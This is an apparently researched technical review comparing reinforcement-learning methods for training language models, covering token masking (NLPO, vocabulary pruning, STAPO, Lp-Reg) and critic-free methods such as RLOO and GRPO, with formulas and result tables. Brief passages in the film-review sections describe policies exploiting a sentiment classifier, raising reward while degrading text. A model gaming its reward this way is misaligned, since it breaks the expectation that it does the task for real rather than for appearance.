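At both other discounts, PPO produced more positive text than NLPO, with lower perplexity. This matters because language models are now usually trained without a discount. With a discount of 0.95, the first token of a 48-token response is credited with about 9% of the final reward, so that discount would hardly be usable for responses of thousands of tokens.

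The most favourable result for NLPO comes from runs with weaker reward models. The researchers used a sentiment classifier trained on only a tenth of the data as the reward. NLPO and PPO scored almost the same on sentiment (0.599 and 0.598) under the classifier trained on all the data. But NLPO's perplexity was 33.5 ± 0.4 and PPO's was 35.9 ± 1.4, a gap of nearly four standard errors. With half the data, NLPO again had the lower perplexity, 33.4 to 36.0, and it varied much less between seeds. A mask that keeps the policy to likely words may therefore limit the damage from a poor reward. That would be useful, though it protects against faults in the reward more than it fixes PPO. The mask also didn't stop the stock phrases when the KL penalty was removed.

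### When the mask hides the right words

The sentence-writing task, CommonGen, shows what can go wrong with a mask taken from the policy. The model is given a few words and must write a sensible sentence that uses them all, such as "a man is throwing a frisbee". T5-base is poor at this before training. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained it with six rewards, each an automatic measure of how well a sentence or its content matches human references. The table gives test-set results in CIDEr, which measures overlap with several human sentences and gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

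| Reward used in training | PPO | NLPO | Supervised, then PPO | Supervised, then NLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 8.67 | 6.96 | 16.23 | 16.21 |
| ROUGE, average of three | 8.21 | 7.55 | 16.07 | 16.35 |
| METEOR | 7.25 | 8.67 | 16.80 | 16.57 |
| SPICE | 6.57 | 4.69 | 16.21 | 15.75 |
| CIDEr | 6.88 | 3.96 | 15.50 | 15.74 |
| SPICE and CIDEr combined | 9.16 | 4.41 | 15.68 | 15.74 |

The untrained model scores 6.20, and supervised training alone reaches 16.39.

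Without supervised training, PPO did better than NLPO with five of the six rewards. With three of them, NLPO ended below the untrained model, which PPO never did. PPO's sentences also included more of the given words. With the combined reward, they included 73% of the words, compared with 49% for NLPO.

The likely reason, as Ramamurthy and colleagues point out, is that a starting policy that has learned little about the task masks out the wrong tokens and never learns that they would have earned a reward. TrufLL's mask helped an untrained policy because it came from a model already trained on the language. NLPO's mask comes from the last copy of the policy, so it reflects only what the policy had learned by then.

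After supervised training, PPO and NLPO performed about equally well. Each scored higher with three of the six rewards, and the averages were 16.08 for PPO and 16.06 for NLPO. Most of these results were no better than supervised training alone, and the highest score of all, 16.80, came from PPO.

In the CommonGen experiment, PPO's choice of tokens was also restricted, because the researchers sampled its training responses with top-k sampling, which excludes all but the $k$ most likely tokens. They had also used top-k with $k = 50$ as the decoding method for film reviews. The CommonGen experiment therefore compared two ways of restricting the choice, and it can't show how PPO would have done with all 32,000 tokens available. The question about the importance ratio under NLPO's mask also applies to top-k sampling.

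### What the human raters preferred

Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that, after supervised training, NLPO beats PPO on all seven tasks by automatic measures and on all five tasks that people rated. Their summary averages over many measures and, for most tasks, over several rewards. The detailed scores for film reviews and CommonGen are less clear-cut. On film reviews, PPO scored higher on sentiment after supervised training, while NLPO had slightly lower perplexity (34.8 against 35.0). On CommonGen, the averages for NLPO and PPO differ by 0.02 points of CIDEr, while results for a single reward typically varied by 0.15 to 0.4 between seeds.

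Human ratings are better evidence for NLPO. Crowdworkers judged the quality and fluency of film reviews, CommonGen sentences, news summaries, table descriptions and conversation. Overall, supervised training followed by NLPO ranked first, supervised training alone second, and supervised training followed by PPO third. Without supervised training, both methods ranked lower, with NLPO level with PPO or slightly ahead. PPO's third place suggests that it sometimes raised the automatic scores while making the text worse for readers. NLPO's mask may have prevented some of this by keeping the policy closer to ordinary wording.

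The film-review ratings show how small the differences were. Three people rated each of 100 texts per model.

| Model | Coherence | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| NLPO | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 3.45 | 3.64 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 3.48 | 3.73 |
| Human text | 4.13 | 3.01 |

The raters agreed only a little better than chance, with agreement on the four trained models between 0.12 and 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When NLPO and PPO started from the same model, the only statistically significant difference between them in the published test was in sentiment, 3.64 against 3.73 (p = 0.035). That p-value is hard to trust, because the same results give a p-value of 0.001 for a difference of 0.06 in sentiment and 0.591 for a difference of 0.15. With 300 ratings per model, a smaller difference shouldn't be so much more significant than a larger one.

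Supervised training followed by NLPO also produced the most striking result, on the task of describing Wikipedia tables. The 220-million-parameter model beat every model on the public leaderboard at the time, many of which had at least three billion parameters. This supports adding reinforcement learning to supervised training, but no leaderboard entry isolated the effect of the mask.

### Comparisons by other researchers

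In 2023, Qian and colleagues, then students at Stanford, ran their own comparison on film reviews. They used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, already fine-tuned on reviews, and had it write 40 tokens after a five-token prompt. Besides top-p, they tried several other rules for choosing the permitted tokens, including epsilon sampling, which removes every token with a probability below a fixed threshold. They took each mask from a periodically updated copy of the policy, because in their tests this made training less variable and usually gave better scores than using the current policy.

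| Rule | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No mask (PPO) | 0.919 | 46.75 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.95$ (NLPO) | 0.982 | 64.35 |
| Epsilon, threshold 0.0000001 | 0.993 | 96.93 |
| Eta (a threshold that depends on uncertainty) | 0.962 | 81.45 |
| Typical sampling | 0.845 | 73.49 |
| Mirostat | 0.678 | 106.13 |

NLPO scored higher than PPO on sentiment but produced less fluent text, so neither method clearly won. In the original experiments without a KL penalty, higher sentiment also came with higher perplexity, because the policy was exploiting the classifier. The top-p sample that Qian and colleagues print suggests the same problem, with a recommendation of the film, a declaration of love for it and then another recommendation.

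The result for epsilon sampling also casts doubt on how much of the difference comes from masking. The threshold was one in ten million, so even if all 50,257 tokens were just below it, their combined probability would be only 0.5%, and at most 18% of 40-token responses would contain one of them. It's hard to see how removing so little could double the perplexity. Differences between individual runs are a more likely explanation, and the published test scores have no error bars. The students had also tuned the masking rules on a toy task of writing increasing numbers.

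Others have used NLPO without testing it against PPO. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a FLAN-T5 model with NLPO to paraphrase sentences so that a text classifier would misjudge them. They then used the paraphrases to make classifiers more robust. They compared their system with a paraphraser that had no reinforcement learning, which measures the effect of the reward, not of the mask. One NLPO run, against a hate speech classifier, never learned an effective policy despite the masking. The formula for the importance ratio in their paper also uses unmasked probabilities.

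### What the original comparison left untested

NLPO's reported gains come from models with at most 220 million parameters, far smaller than the largest InstructGPT model of the same year. A larger model usually puts more of its probability on sensible tokens, so a mask would have fewer harmful ones to remove, but a larger model could also make the mask more accurate. No experiment on GRUE separates these effects.

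Ramamurthy and colleagues did not test REINFORCE, explaining in a footnote that earlier work had shown PPO to be strictly better in several domains. They cite the original PPO paper, which didn't test language tasks, so the result may not carry over to them. Without a simpler baseline, the experiments can't show whether any improvement over PPO came from the mask or would also have come from removing part of PPO.

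The value network may also confound the comparison. In the GRUE experiments it started as a copy of the language model with a random final layer, and the paper describes no phase in which it was trained alone. In later work on long reasoning, training collapsed without value pretraining and succeeded with it. NLPO's mask makes responses less varied, which could make their rewards easier for a poor value network to predict. If so, a better value network would remove some of NLPO's benefit.

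The runs were also short. If each of the 64,000 steps in a film-review run was one token, as in the researchers' definition of the task, the policy wrote only about 1,300 continuations, compared with InstructGPT's 256,000 responses. Many of the collapses in later work happened after hundreds of updates, whereas a film-review run had only 50 rounds of sampling. Averages over five seeds at the end of such a run are weak evidence of how often training would collapse if it continued.

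Finally, a top-p mask of 0.9 is a coarse test of whether very unlikely tokens do harm, because it can exclude up to 10% of the probability at each step, much of which belongs to ordinary words. Extremely unlikely tokens also hardly ever appear in a 48-token review, so a proper test needs responses of thousands of tokens and a mask that removes far less probability.

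## Does removing unlikely tokens stabilise training on long responses?

In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) came much closer than the NLPO experiments to properly testing whether very unlikely tokens do harm. They trained a model on responses of up to 16,384 tokens, using a mask to remove only tokens that had almost no chance of being chosen. Training collapsed without the mask and stayed stable with it. But they used RLOO instead of PPO and give few details of the runs, and their mathematical argument doesn't explain why the mask should work where they applied it.

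### A mask for the extreme tail

The method uses min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the most likely token's probability. Li and colleagues set $\kappa = e^{-13}$, or about 0.0000023. Since probabilities are proportional to $e^{z}$, where $z$ is a token's raw score, the rule amounts to keeping token $a$ if

$$z_a \ge z_{\max} - 13.$$

If the top token has a probability of 0.9, the mask removes tokens with probabilities below about 0.000002. If the top token has a probability of only 0.05, the cutoff falls to about 0.0000001, so the mask keeps more tokens when there are more reasonable ways to continue.

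The sampling program and the training program each mask the other tokens according to their own probabilities, and the importance ratio compares one masked probability with the other. This avoids the inconsistency in NLPO's published ratio. If $V$ is the set of kept tokens and the sampler chose token $a$, the gradient with respect to the raw scores is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi^{\text{mask}}(a)}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[j=a] - \pi^{\text{mask}}(j) & \text{if } j \in V,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

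The formula treats the set $V$ as fixed during the update, because nobody can differentiate a decision to include or exclude a token.

Li and colleagues argue that removing unlikely tokens keeps the numerical errors of more than 100,000 of them out of the gradient, but those tokens had little influence on it. If their combined probability is 0.0001, removing them changes the gradient for a kept token by only about 0.0001, and the gradient is usually hundreds or thousands of times larger than that. Nearly all the benefit must therefore come from responses in which the sampler would otherwise have picked one of the removed tokens.

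One program may keep a token near the cutoff while the other excludes it. If the sampler chooses a token that the training program excludes, the ratio is practically zero. Li and colleagues also discard any response containing a token with a ratio below 0.0001, so one such token removes the whole response from the update. They applied this rule to every method they compared, so even their unmasked baseline had some protection against extreme mismatch.

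### One experiment, sparsely reported

The experiment trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems using RLOO, which has no value network, with 16 responses per prompt. The software generated each batch with the current weights and made one update from it, so any gap between the two programs' probabilities came from numerical differences.

Li and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between the two programs and the score on AIME25, the competition's 2025 edition, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. With plain RLOO, the divergence rose sharply early on and training collapsed. Truncated importance sampling, which caps large correction weights, left a persistent mismatch and gave poor results. With pruning, the divergence stayed stable and the model kept learning. The best score came from combining pruning with masked importance sampling, which ignores tokens whose ratios are out of range,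 and was 26.55% higher than plain RLOO's best.

That figure is relative. If plain RLOO had peaked at 20%, the combination would have reached about 25.3%, which is between one and two more of AIME's 30 problems. The comparison also favours pruning. Plain RLOO collapsed soon after it started, so its peak comes from a short period of learning, and any method that prevented the collapse would probably have passed it. The combined run also used masked importance sampling, and the paper doesn't report how much pruning added to masked importance sampling alone, which is the comparison an engineer would need.

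The settings of the competing methods are also unclear. Li and colleagues give "0.2" as the threshold for both truncated and masked importance sampling. If this were a cap on the ratio, truncation would set nearly every weight to 0.2 and correct almost nothing. It may instead be a margin around 1, but they don't explain.

All the results are in one two-panel figure. The paper doesn't state how many runs or random seeds the curves represent, so it is safest to assume one run per method. Pruning probably helped prevent collapse, because the difference between a collapsed run and a stable one is so large. But the same method can collapse in one run and not in another, as in the EasyPPO tests, so a single stable run doesn't show how often pruning works.

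### The error bound doesn't justify the cutoff

Li and colleagues' theoretical case starts from the numerical errors. They assume that the sampler's raw score for each token differs from the training program's by at most $\varepsilon_{\max}$. To a close approximation, the log-probability of token $a$ then changes by

$$(1-p_a)\,\varepsilon_a - \sum_{k \ne a} p_k\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ the error in its score. The probabilities of the other tokens add up to $1-p_a$, so neither term can exceed $(1-p_a)\,\varepsilon_{\max}$, and the mismatch $\Delta_a$ between the two log-probabilities satisfies

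$$|\Delta_a| \le 2\,\varepsilon_{\max}\,(1-p_a).$$

The bound correctly shows that very likely tokens are safe. It says almost nothing about where to cut:

| Probability of the token | Largest possible mismatch, in units of $\varepsilon_{\max}$ |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 0.0000023 | 1.999995 |
| 0.000000001 | practically 2 |

The largest possible error for a one-in-a-billion token is only 1% larger than for a token with a probability of 0.01, which the mask keeps. If errors of this size were enough to destabilise training, the mask would also have to remove most of the policy's second and third choices. Under the paper's own assumptions, no token's mismatch can exceed $2\,\varepsilon_{\max}$, although it calls the instability of the tail "unbounded".

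A further result concerns the direction of the errors. The sampler is more likely to choose a token when its error happens to have raised that token's probability, so the sampled tokens tend to be ones that the sampler overrates. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the most likely gap between the two log-probabilities is about

$$\sigma^2\Big[(1-p_a)(1-p'_a) + \sum_{k\ne a} p_k\,p'_k\Big],$$

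where $p'$ is the sampler's probability. This is a real bias, and it can add up over a long response. But where the top token has a probability of 0.99, the gap is about $1.98\,\sigma^2$ for a one-in-a-million token and $1.96\,\sigma^2$ for a token with a probability of 0.01. Again the extreme tail doesn't stand out.

The weak point is probably the assumption that every token's error has the same limit. Rounding gives one reason to doubt it. If a program stores log-probabilities in bfloat16, neighbouring numbers are 1/32 apart near a probability of 0.01, 1/16 apart near one in a million and 1/8 apart near one in a billion. Errors would then grow gradually as tokens become rarer, which supports removing the tail, but they would not jump at $e^{-13}$. Li and colleagues call their cutoff an optimal balance. They warn that $10^{-2}$ might remove valid reasoning and $10^{-20}$ might keep harmful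 tokens, but show no runs with other values.

Pruning might also help for a reason unrelated to mismatch. Even if both programs gave identical probabilities, one absurd token could derail a long solution, and the chance of sampling one grows with length. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Repeating it with programs that do give identical probabilities would separate them, because any remaining benefit of the mask couldn't come from mismatch.

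### How much does the mask exclude?

Pruning changes the goal of training, because the policy now maximises its reward under the mask. Li and colleagues bound the cost of this change by

$$|J_{\text{mask}} - J| \le R_{\max}\,T\,(1 - Z_{\min}),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $T$ the number of tokens and $Z_{\min}$ the smallest total probability that the mask keeps at any step. They conclude that the cost is negligible, since the kept probability is "effectively 1.0 in nearly all contexts".

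The cutoff alone doesn't guarantee that. If all but one of a Qwen3 model's 152,000 tokens were just below the cutoff, each would have 0.0000023 times the top token's probability, and together they would hold about a quarter of the total. Over 16,384 tokens, the bound would then be about 4,200, although the reward can't exceed 1. No trained model spreads its probability like this, but the claim still needs measurements to support it, and the paper reports none. To guarantee that the cutoff lowers the expected reward by less than 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, the excluded probability would have to stay below about 0.0000006 per step.

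The bound depends on $T(1-Z_{\min})$, an upper limit on the chance that the unmasked policy would choose an excluded token somewhere in a response, which is the only way a response can differ between the two policies. If only 1% of responses would have contained an excluded token, masking does little harm, but it also leaves the other 99% almost untouched, so the few it does affect must have been destructive enough to cause the collapse. If half of all responses would have contained one, the mask could plausibly help, but the bound no longer shows that it does little harm. Masking could still both stabilise training and do little harm, for instance if a few responses with extreme ratios ruin training, or if removing the tokens mostly turns wrong answers into right ones. Logging the total probability of the kept tokens during training would show which case applies. The published code doesn't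 compute it, because it sets the mask from the raw scores alone.

### Keeping the sampler's mask

DeepSeek also masks unlikely tokens in training, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The company trained the model with GRPO on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together. It sampled with top-p to avoid extremely unlikely tokens, which training might otherwise have reinforced.

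DeepSeek keeps the importance ratio consistent with a method it calls Keep Sampling Mask, which saves the set of tokens permitted at each position during sampling and applies the same set when computing the current policy's probabilities. In Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning, the training program computes its own set instead, which saves storage but allows the two sets to differ. With a saved mask, every sampled token is also permitted in training, so no response is lost because the sets differ near the cutoff.

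The only evidence for the practice is DeepSeek's one-sentence report that top-p sampling with the saved mask "effectively preserves language consistency", meaning the model doesn't drift between languages while it reasons. The passage has no numbers or comparison run. DeepSeek also gave a separate reward for language consistency on reasoning and agent tasks, so the consistency can't be attributed to the mask alone. To stabilise the same training, DeepSeek also corrected its KL estimate, removed some wrong responses on which the policy had changed too much, and reused the sampler's choice of subnetworks. The report is good evidence that a leading developer found masking workable at scale, but it isn't evidence that masking prevents collapse.

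The passage doesn't give the value of $p$ either. NVIDIA recommends a top-p of 0.95 for running the finished model, but DeepSeek may have used a different value in training. At 0.95, the mask could remove up to 5% of the probability at each step, far more than a cutoff of $e^{-13}$ normally would. The two methods may therefore restrict the policy to very different degrees, even though they have the same form.

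### Silencing rare tokens in correct answers

A developer can also let the policy choose rare tokens but stop it from learning to repeat them. *STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that "spurious" tokens make training unstable. These are rare tokens that add nothing to a correct answer but get reinforced because the answer as a whole earned a reward. In one example, the model writes that 6901 equals 67 × 103 − 1. The "− 1" is wrong, but the final answer is right, so GRPO makes the mistake more likely.

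Removing all rare tokens from the update didn't work. When Liu and colleagues ignored every unlikely token in correct answers, the policy's entropy collapsed. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and it is zero when the policy is certain of the next token. A formula they use for the change in entropy $H$ after a small update explains the collapse:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\pi_a\Big(\log \pi_a - \sum_b \pi_b\log\pi_b\Big)\big(A_a - \bar A\big),$$

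where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_a$ the advantage of the sampled token and $\bar A$ the average advantage at that position. The first bracket is negative for a token that is rarer than usual. If its advantage is above average, entropy rises. Rewarding rare tokens keeps the policy's choices open, and without those updates the remaining ones close them.

STAPO therefore drops a token from the update only if the response was correct, the token's probability is below 0.002, and the policy's entropy at that position is in the lowest 75% for such tokens in the minibatch. The entropy condition is meant to keep rare tokens sampled where the policy had many plausible choices, because these are more likely to be useful exploration and less likely to be mistakes. In the final runs, the rule removed fewer than one token in 10,000 after the start of training.

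Liu and colleagues also point out that rare tokens have larger gradients where the policy is confident, but the effect is small. By the formula they take from Yang and colleagues, the squared length of a very rare token's gradient is about $1 + \sum_j \pi_j^2$. This is close to 1 when the policy is very unsure and close to 2 when it is nearly certain, so confidence makes the gradient at most about 1.4 times as long. It seems more plausible that these updates do harm because they reinforce mistakes.

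The experiments used three Qwen3 base models, trained on mathematics with responses of up to 15,000 tokens. STAPO adds the rule for silencing tokens to JustRL, a variant of GRPO with an upper clipping limit of 1.28, so comparing the two isolates the rule's effect. The scores are averages over six benchmarks. In the last two columns, the models answered with a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

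| Model size (billions of parameters) | JustRL, all tokens allowed | STAPO, all tokens allowed | JustRL, restricted | STAPO, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 31.10 | 36.85 | 34.73 | 36.74 |
| 8 | 50.70 | 60.96 | 56.42 | 60.18 |
| 14 | 55.74 | 67.76 | 66.71 | 67.80 |

The rule helped in every comparison, so it has more systematic support than Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning. But most of the gain disappears when both models answer with restricted sampling. For the largest model, the gap shrinks from 12 points to about one. JustRL seems to have learned nearly as much mathematics as STAPO but to give too much probability to bad tokens, which restricted sampling can exclude after training.

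A comparison of several removal rules on the smallest model supports the entropy condition. Removing unlikely tokens at low-entropy positions worked best, removing them at high-entropy positions clearly hurt performance, and choosing at random fell in between. The published scores don't show how much results vary between training runs.

Liu and colleagues' published examples can also be used to check the $e^{-13}$ cutoff, because they list the probability of each rare token and of the most likely alternative.

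| What the policy wrote | Its probability | Likeliest alternative | Fraction of the top token's probability | Removed by a cutoff of $e^{-13}$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lines must be "broken" | 0.0471% | "removed", 85.53% | 0.00055 | No |
| 67 × 103 "−" 1 | 0.0202% | end of the formula, 99.48% | 0.00020 | No |
| an extra "3", turning 21 into 213 | 0.0017% | end of the formula, 99.98% | 0.000017 | No |
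| "y", the start of a meaningless "yea" | 0.0003% | "be", 88.02% | 0.0000034 | No |
| "discard" instead of a noun | 0.0001% | "maximal", 85.89% | 0.0000012 | Yes |

Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning would have removed only one token, "discard", out of a dozen published examples that include these five. If the tokens that Liu and colleagues silence destabilise training, a cutoff of $e^{-13}$ is far too low to remove most of them. If pruning nevertheless prevented a collapse, as in Li and colleagues' run, it probably did so by removing a different and rarer kind of token.

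Some of the dozen don't look like errors. One is "calculation" in "a Python calculation", where the policy usually writes "code". Another is "between" in a sentence about dividing sweets between 21 people, where "among" was more likely. A token's low probability is a useful warning sign when the policy is confident at that position, but it also catches unusual wording.

### Protecting rare tokens in wrong answers

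Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that training can also suffer when the policy loses useful unlikely tokens. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which they call reasoning sparks, often begin a new line of reasoning and are often unlikely when the policy chooses them. Many of the attempts they begin fail, and GRPO penalises every token in a failed response, so over time the policy uses these words less and stops exploring. An entropy bonus doesn't solve this, because it also raises the probabilities of words that make no sense in the context, such as "cost" or "fine" in the middle of a proof.

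Lp-Reg first builds a filtered copy of the policy's probabilities. It removes tokens below 0.02 times the top token's probability as presumed noise and rescales the rest. It then penalises the policy for drifting from this copy, but only at positions where the sampled token survived the filter, is among the least likely 0.5% or 1% of tokens in the batch, and has a negative advantage.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. The "80/20" method updates only on the 20% of tokens where the policy is most uncertain.

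| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 48.56% | 57.43% |
| The same with an entropy bonus | 23.32% | 50.40% |
| 80/20, one update per batch | 50.73% | 57.51% |
| Lp-Reg, one update per batch | 52.54% | 60.17% |
| Best rival with eight updates per batch | 51.49% | 57.29% |
| Lp-Reg, eight updates per batch | 50.60% | 57.08% |

Lp-Reg scored highest on both models with one update per batch, but with eight updates another method scored slightly higher on each model. These are each method's best scores at any point in training, so they don't show which runs later collapsed. A single Lp-Reg run of 3,000 steps on the larger model is better evidence of stability. It took 81,204 GPU-hours and kept improving, but the comparisons with other methods stopped at about 800 or 1,000 steps.

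The formula suggests that Lp-Reg has more in common with pruning than its name implies. With one update per batch, the cleaned copy comes from the current policy itself. If $Z$ is the total probability of the tokens that survive the filter, each has the probability $\pi_\theta/Z$ in the copy, and the penalty becomes

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) = \sum_{k \text{ kept}} \frac{\pi_\theta(k)}{Z}\,\log\frac{1}{Z} = -\log Z.$$

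The penalty depends only on how much probability lies below the cutoff. It moves probability out of the tail and shares it among the surviving tokens in proportion to what they already have. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.03 and the tail has 0.05. The penalty raises the raw score of "wait" in proportion to $0.03 \times 0.05/0.95 \approx 0.0016$, while an advantage of −1 lowers it in proportion to 0.97, so the penalty gives "wait" hardly any direct protection. The best version of Lp-Reg may therefore work largely by taking probability from the tail, which leaves room for rare but sensible words.

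Huang and colleagues report that training collapsed when they removed the filter, and they conclude that protecting the extreme tail is harmful. This test is hard to interpret because, without a filter, the copy would equal the policy and the penalty would be zero. The altered version must therefore have differed in some other way, and their description suggests that it also blocked updates on tokens below the cutoff. Their comparison of cutoffs is easier to interpret. A fixed cutoff of 0.02 did worse than one set relative to the top token's probability, but still much better than plain GRPO.

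### Where the two sides really disagree

Liu and colleagues treat rare tokens as a source of noise and Huang and colleagues treat them as a source of new reasoning, but they mostly mean different tokens. All dozen published examples of spurious tokens fall below Lp-Reg's cutoff, so Lp-Reg would also classify them as noise. Both groups also consider "wait" worth keeping.

| Method | Tokens it treats as too unlikely | What it does |
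|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning | Below 0.0000023 of the top token's probability | The policy can't choose them |
| STAPO | Probability below 0.002, where the policy is fairly sure | Correct answers don't reinforce them |
| Lp-Reg | Below 0.02 of the top token's probability | Gives them no protection and reduces their probability |

STAPO also changes the updates from correct answers, while Lp-Reg changes those from wrong ones, so an engineer could use both. The entropy formula explains why the two groups saw opposite problems. Rewarding rare tokens in correct answers raises entropy, and penalising them in wrong answers lowers it. Liu and colleagues started from JustRL, whose looser clipping lets rare tokens become more likely, and its entropy became too high. Huang and colleagues started from plain GRPO, where entropy fell. Plain GRPO's entropy also collapsed in Liu and colleagues'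 runs, so the two groups' results agree more than their explanations do.

The remaining dispute is over rare tokens at positions where the policy is confident. Such a token is usually a mistake, but a policy that is confidently wrong can only correct itself by choosing a token it considers unlikely. If the policy gives "wait" a probability of 0.0005 after a mistaken step, STAPO will probably not reinforce the correction, even when it leads to the right answer. These cases seem to be a minority, since Liu and colleagues' word counts show that the tokens they silence are mostly digits and symbols. But the counts don't measure how much a few successful corrections would help training.

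This is a reason to set a very low cutoff for a mask that makes tokens impossible to choose. A token just below $e^{-13}$ would come up at a given position about once in 440,000 attempts, so the policy loses almost nothing by never trying it. A cutoff at 0.001 of the top token's probability would remove nine of the dozen spurious examples, and two of the three it kept would be harmless wording. But it would also remove the correction in the example above. A cutoff at 0.02, the value in Lp-Reg's filter, would probably be much too strict as a hard mask. In the Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues measured, the tokens outside the top 16 held up to 10% of the probability, and most of those tokens would fall below this cutoff.

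The compromise that best fits these results is a hard mask near $e^{-13}$, with softer rules such as STAPO's for the tokens above it, so that the policy can still sample them. Nobody has tested this combination, and the middle of the range is largely unexplored. Huang and colleagues found that sensible rare words have higher average probabilities than senseless ones, but they examined only the 64 most likely tokens at each position, so their finding doesn't cover the tokens that Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning removes.

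None of these experiments used PPO with a value network. That matters most for STAPO, because an accurate value network would already stop correct answers from reinforcing the slips in them. In practice, though, value networks predict nearly the same value throughout a response, so they probably wouldn't prevent this.

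## Do methods without a value network do better than PPO?

If a value network's predictions barely change within a response, a simple average could work almost as well. Methods without a value network use the average reward of several responses instead. They don't change the vocabulary, and during 2025 they became the usual choice for training open models on checkable rewards. In 2026, several groups returned to value networks for long tasks. Which approach does better seems to depend on the task, how well the value network is trained, and how many responses go into each update.

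### Averages in place of a network

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others. If response $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its baseline and advantage are

$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j, \qquad A_i = R_i - b_i.$$

The policy samples the responses independently, so $b_i$ does not depend on response $i$. Subtracting $b_i$ therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, so RLOO's estimate is unbiased.

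GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the average $\bar R$ of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here the baseline does depend on the response, but the subtraction does no harm. It expands to

$$R_i - \bar R = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j,$$

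and the last term averages to zero in the gradient, as any independent baseline does. What remains is $1 - 1/K$ times the true gradient, which is slightly too short but points the right way. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use this argument to defend the group average. It covers Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by $\sigma_R$, but not GRPO itself.

Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. For a correct response, the other three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so RLOO's baseline is 1/3 and the advantage is 2/3. For a wrong response, the other three are 1, 0 and 1, so the baseline is 2/3 and the advantage is −2/3. For GRPO, the average and standard deviation of all four rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table also includes a group with only one correct response.

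| Method | Rewards 1, 0, 0, 1: correct, wrong | Rewards 1, 0, 0, 0: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.67, −0.67 | +1.00, −0.33 |
| GRPO | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.75, −0.25 |

Within a group, the three methods' advantages differ only in scale. RLOO's are always 4/3 of Dr. GRPO's when $K = 4$, but GRPO's are 2 times Dr. GRPO's in one group and 2.3 times in the other, so GRPO gives some prompts more weight. RLOO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while the standard version of GRPO adds it to the loss, according to Lambert. GRPO also keeps PPO's clip.

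Other critic-free methods compute the baseline differently. ReMax has the policy write one extra response, always choosing the most likely token, and subtracts that response's reward from the sampled response's reward. REINFORCE++ compares each response's reward with those of the whole batch, so it can work with one response per prompt, but it tends to overrate responses to easy prompts and underrate responses to hard ones.

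### Memory against samples

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a value network roughly doubles the memory needed for training, because it has its own weights, gradients and optimiser state. Methods without a value network save that memory but usually need several responses to each prompt. The total number of responses can stay the same if each batch covers fewer different prompts. For example, a batch of 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 prompts with PPO, or 64 prompts with GRPO in groups of 16.

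Groups also cause delays when response times vary a lot, because GRPO can't compute any advantages for a group until its slowest response has finished. If one response in 20 is very slow, 56% of groups of 16 will contain at least one slow response. The policy may be updated while the finished responses wait, which makes them stale. This is Hou and colleagues' main reason for using a value network and a single response per prompt.

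Removing the value network saves less compute when generating responses takes up most of it. In Wei and colleagues' runs with agents that use a command line, generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time.

### What the group average gets wrong

A group whose responses all earn the same reward teaches the policy nothing, because every advantage is zero. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

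$$p^K + (1-p)^K.$$

With groups of 16, all the responses get the same reward 85% of the time for a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, and 44% of the time for one that it solves either 5% or 95% of the time. Sampling these groups still uses compute. A value network can get a small training signal from such a group. If it correctly predicts a success rate of 0.05 and all 16 responses fail, each gets an advantage of −0.05 at the start, and the network's prediction may also fall at the point where a response goes wrong.

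GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes what the policy learns to maximise. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a large group, the average gradient for one prompt is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

The policy therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate. The gradient is multiplied by 2 for a prompt solved half the time, and by 4.6 for one solved 5% or 95% of the time. In practice the distortion is smaller. Wei and colleagues point out that any group of up to 16 responses with both successes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so the weights differ by a factor of about two at most.

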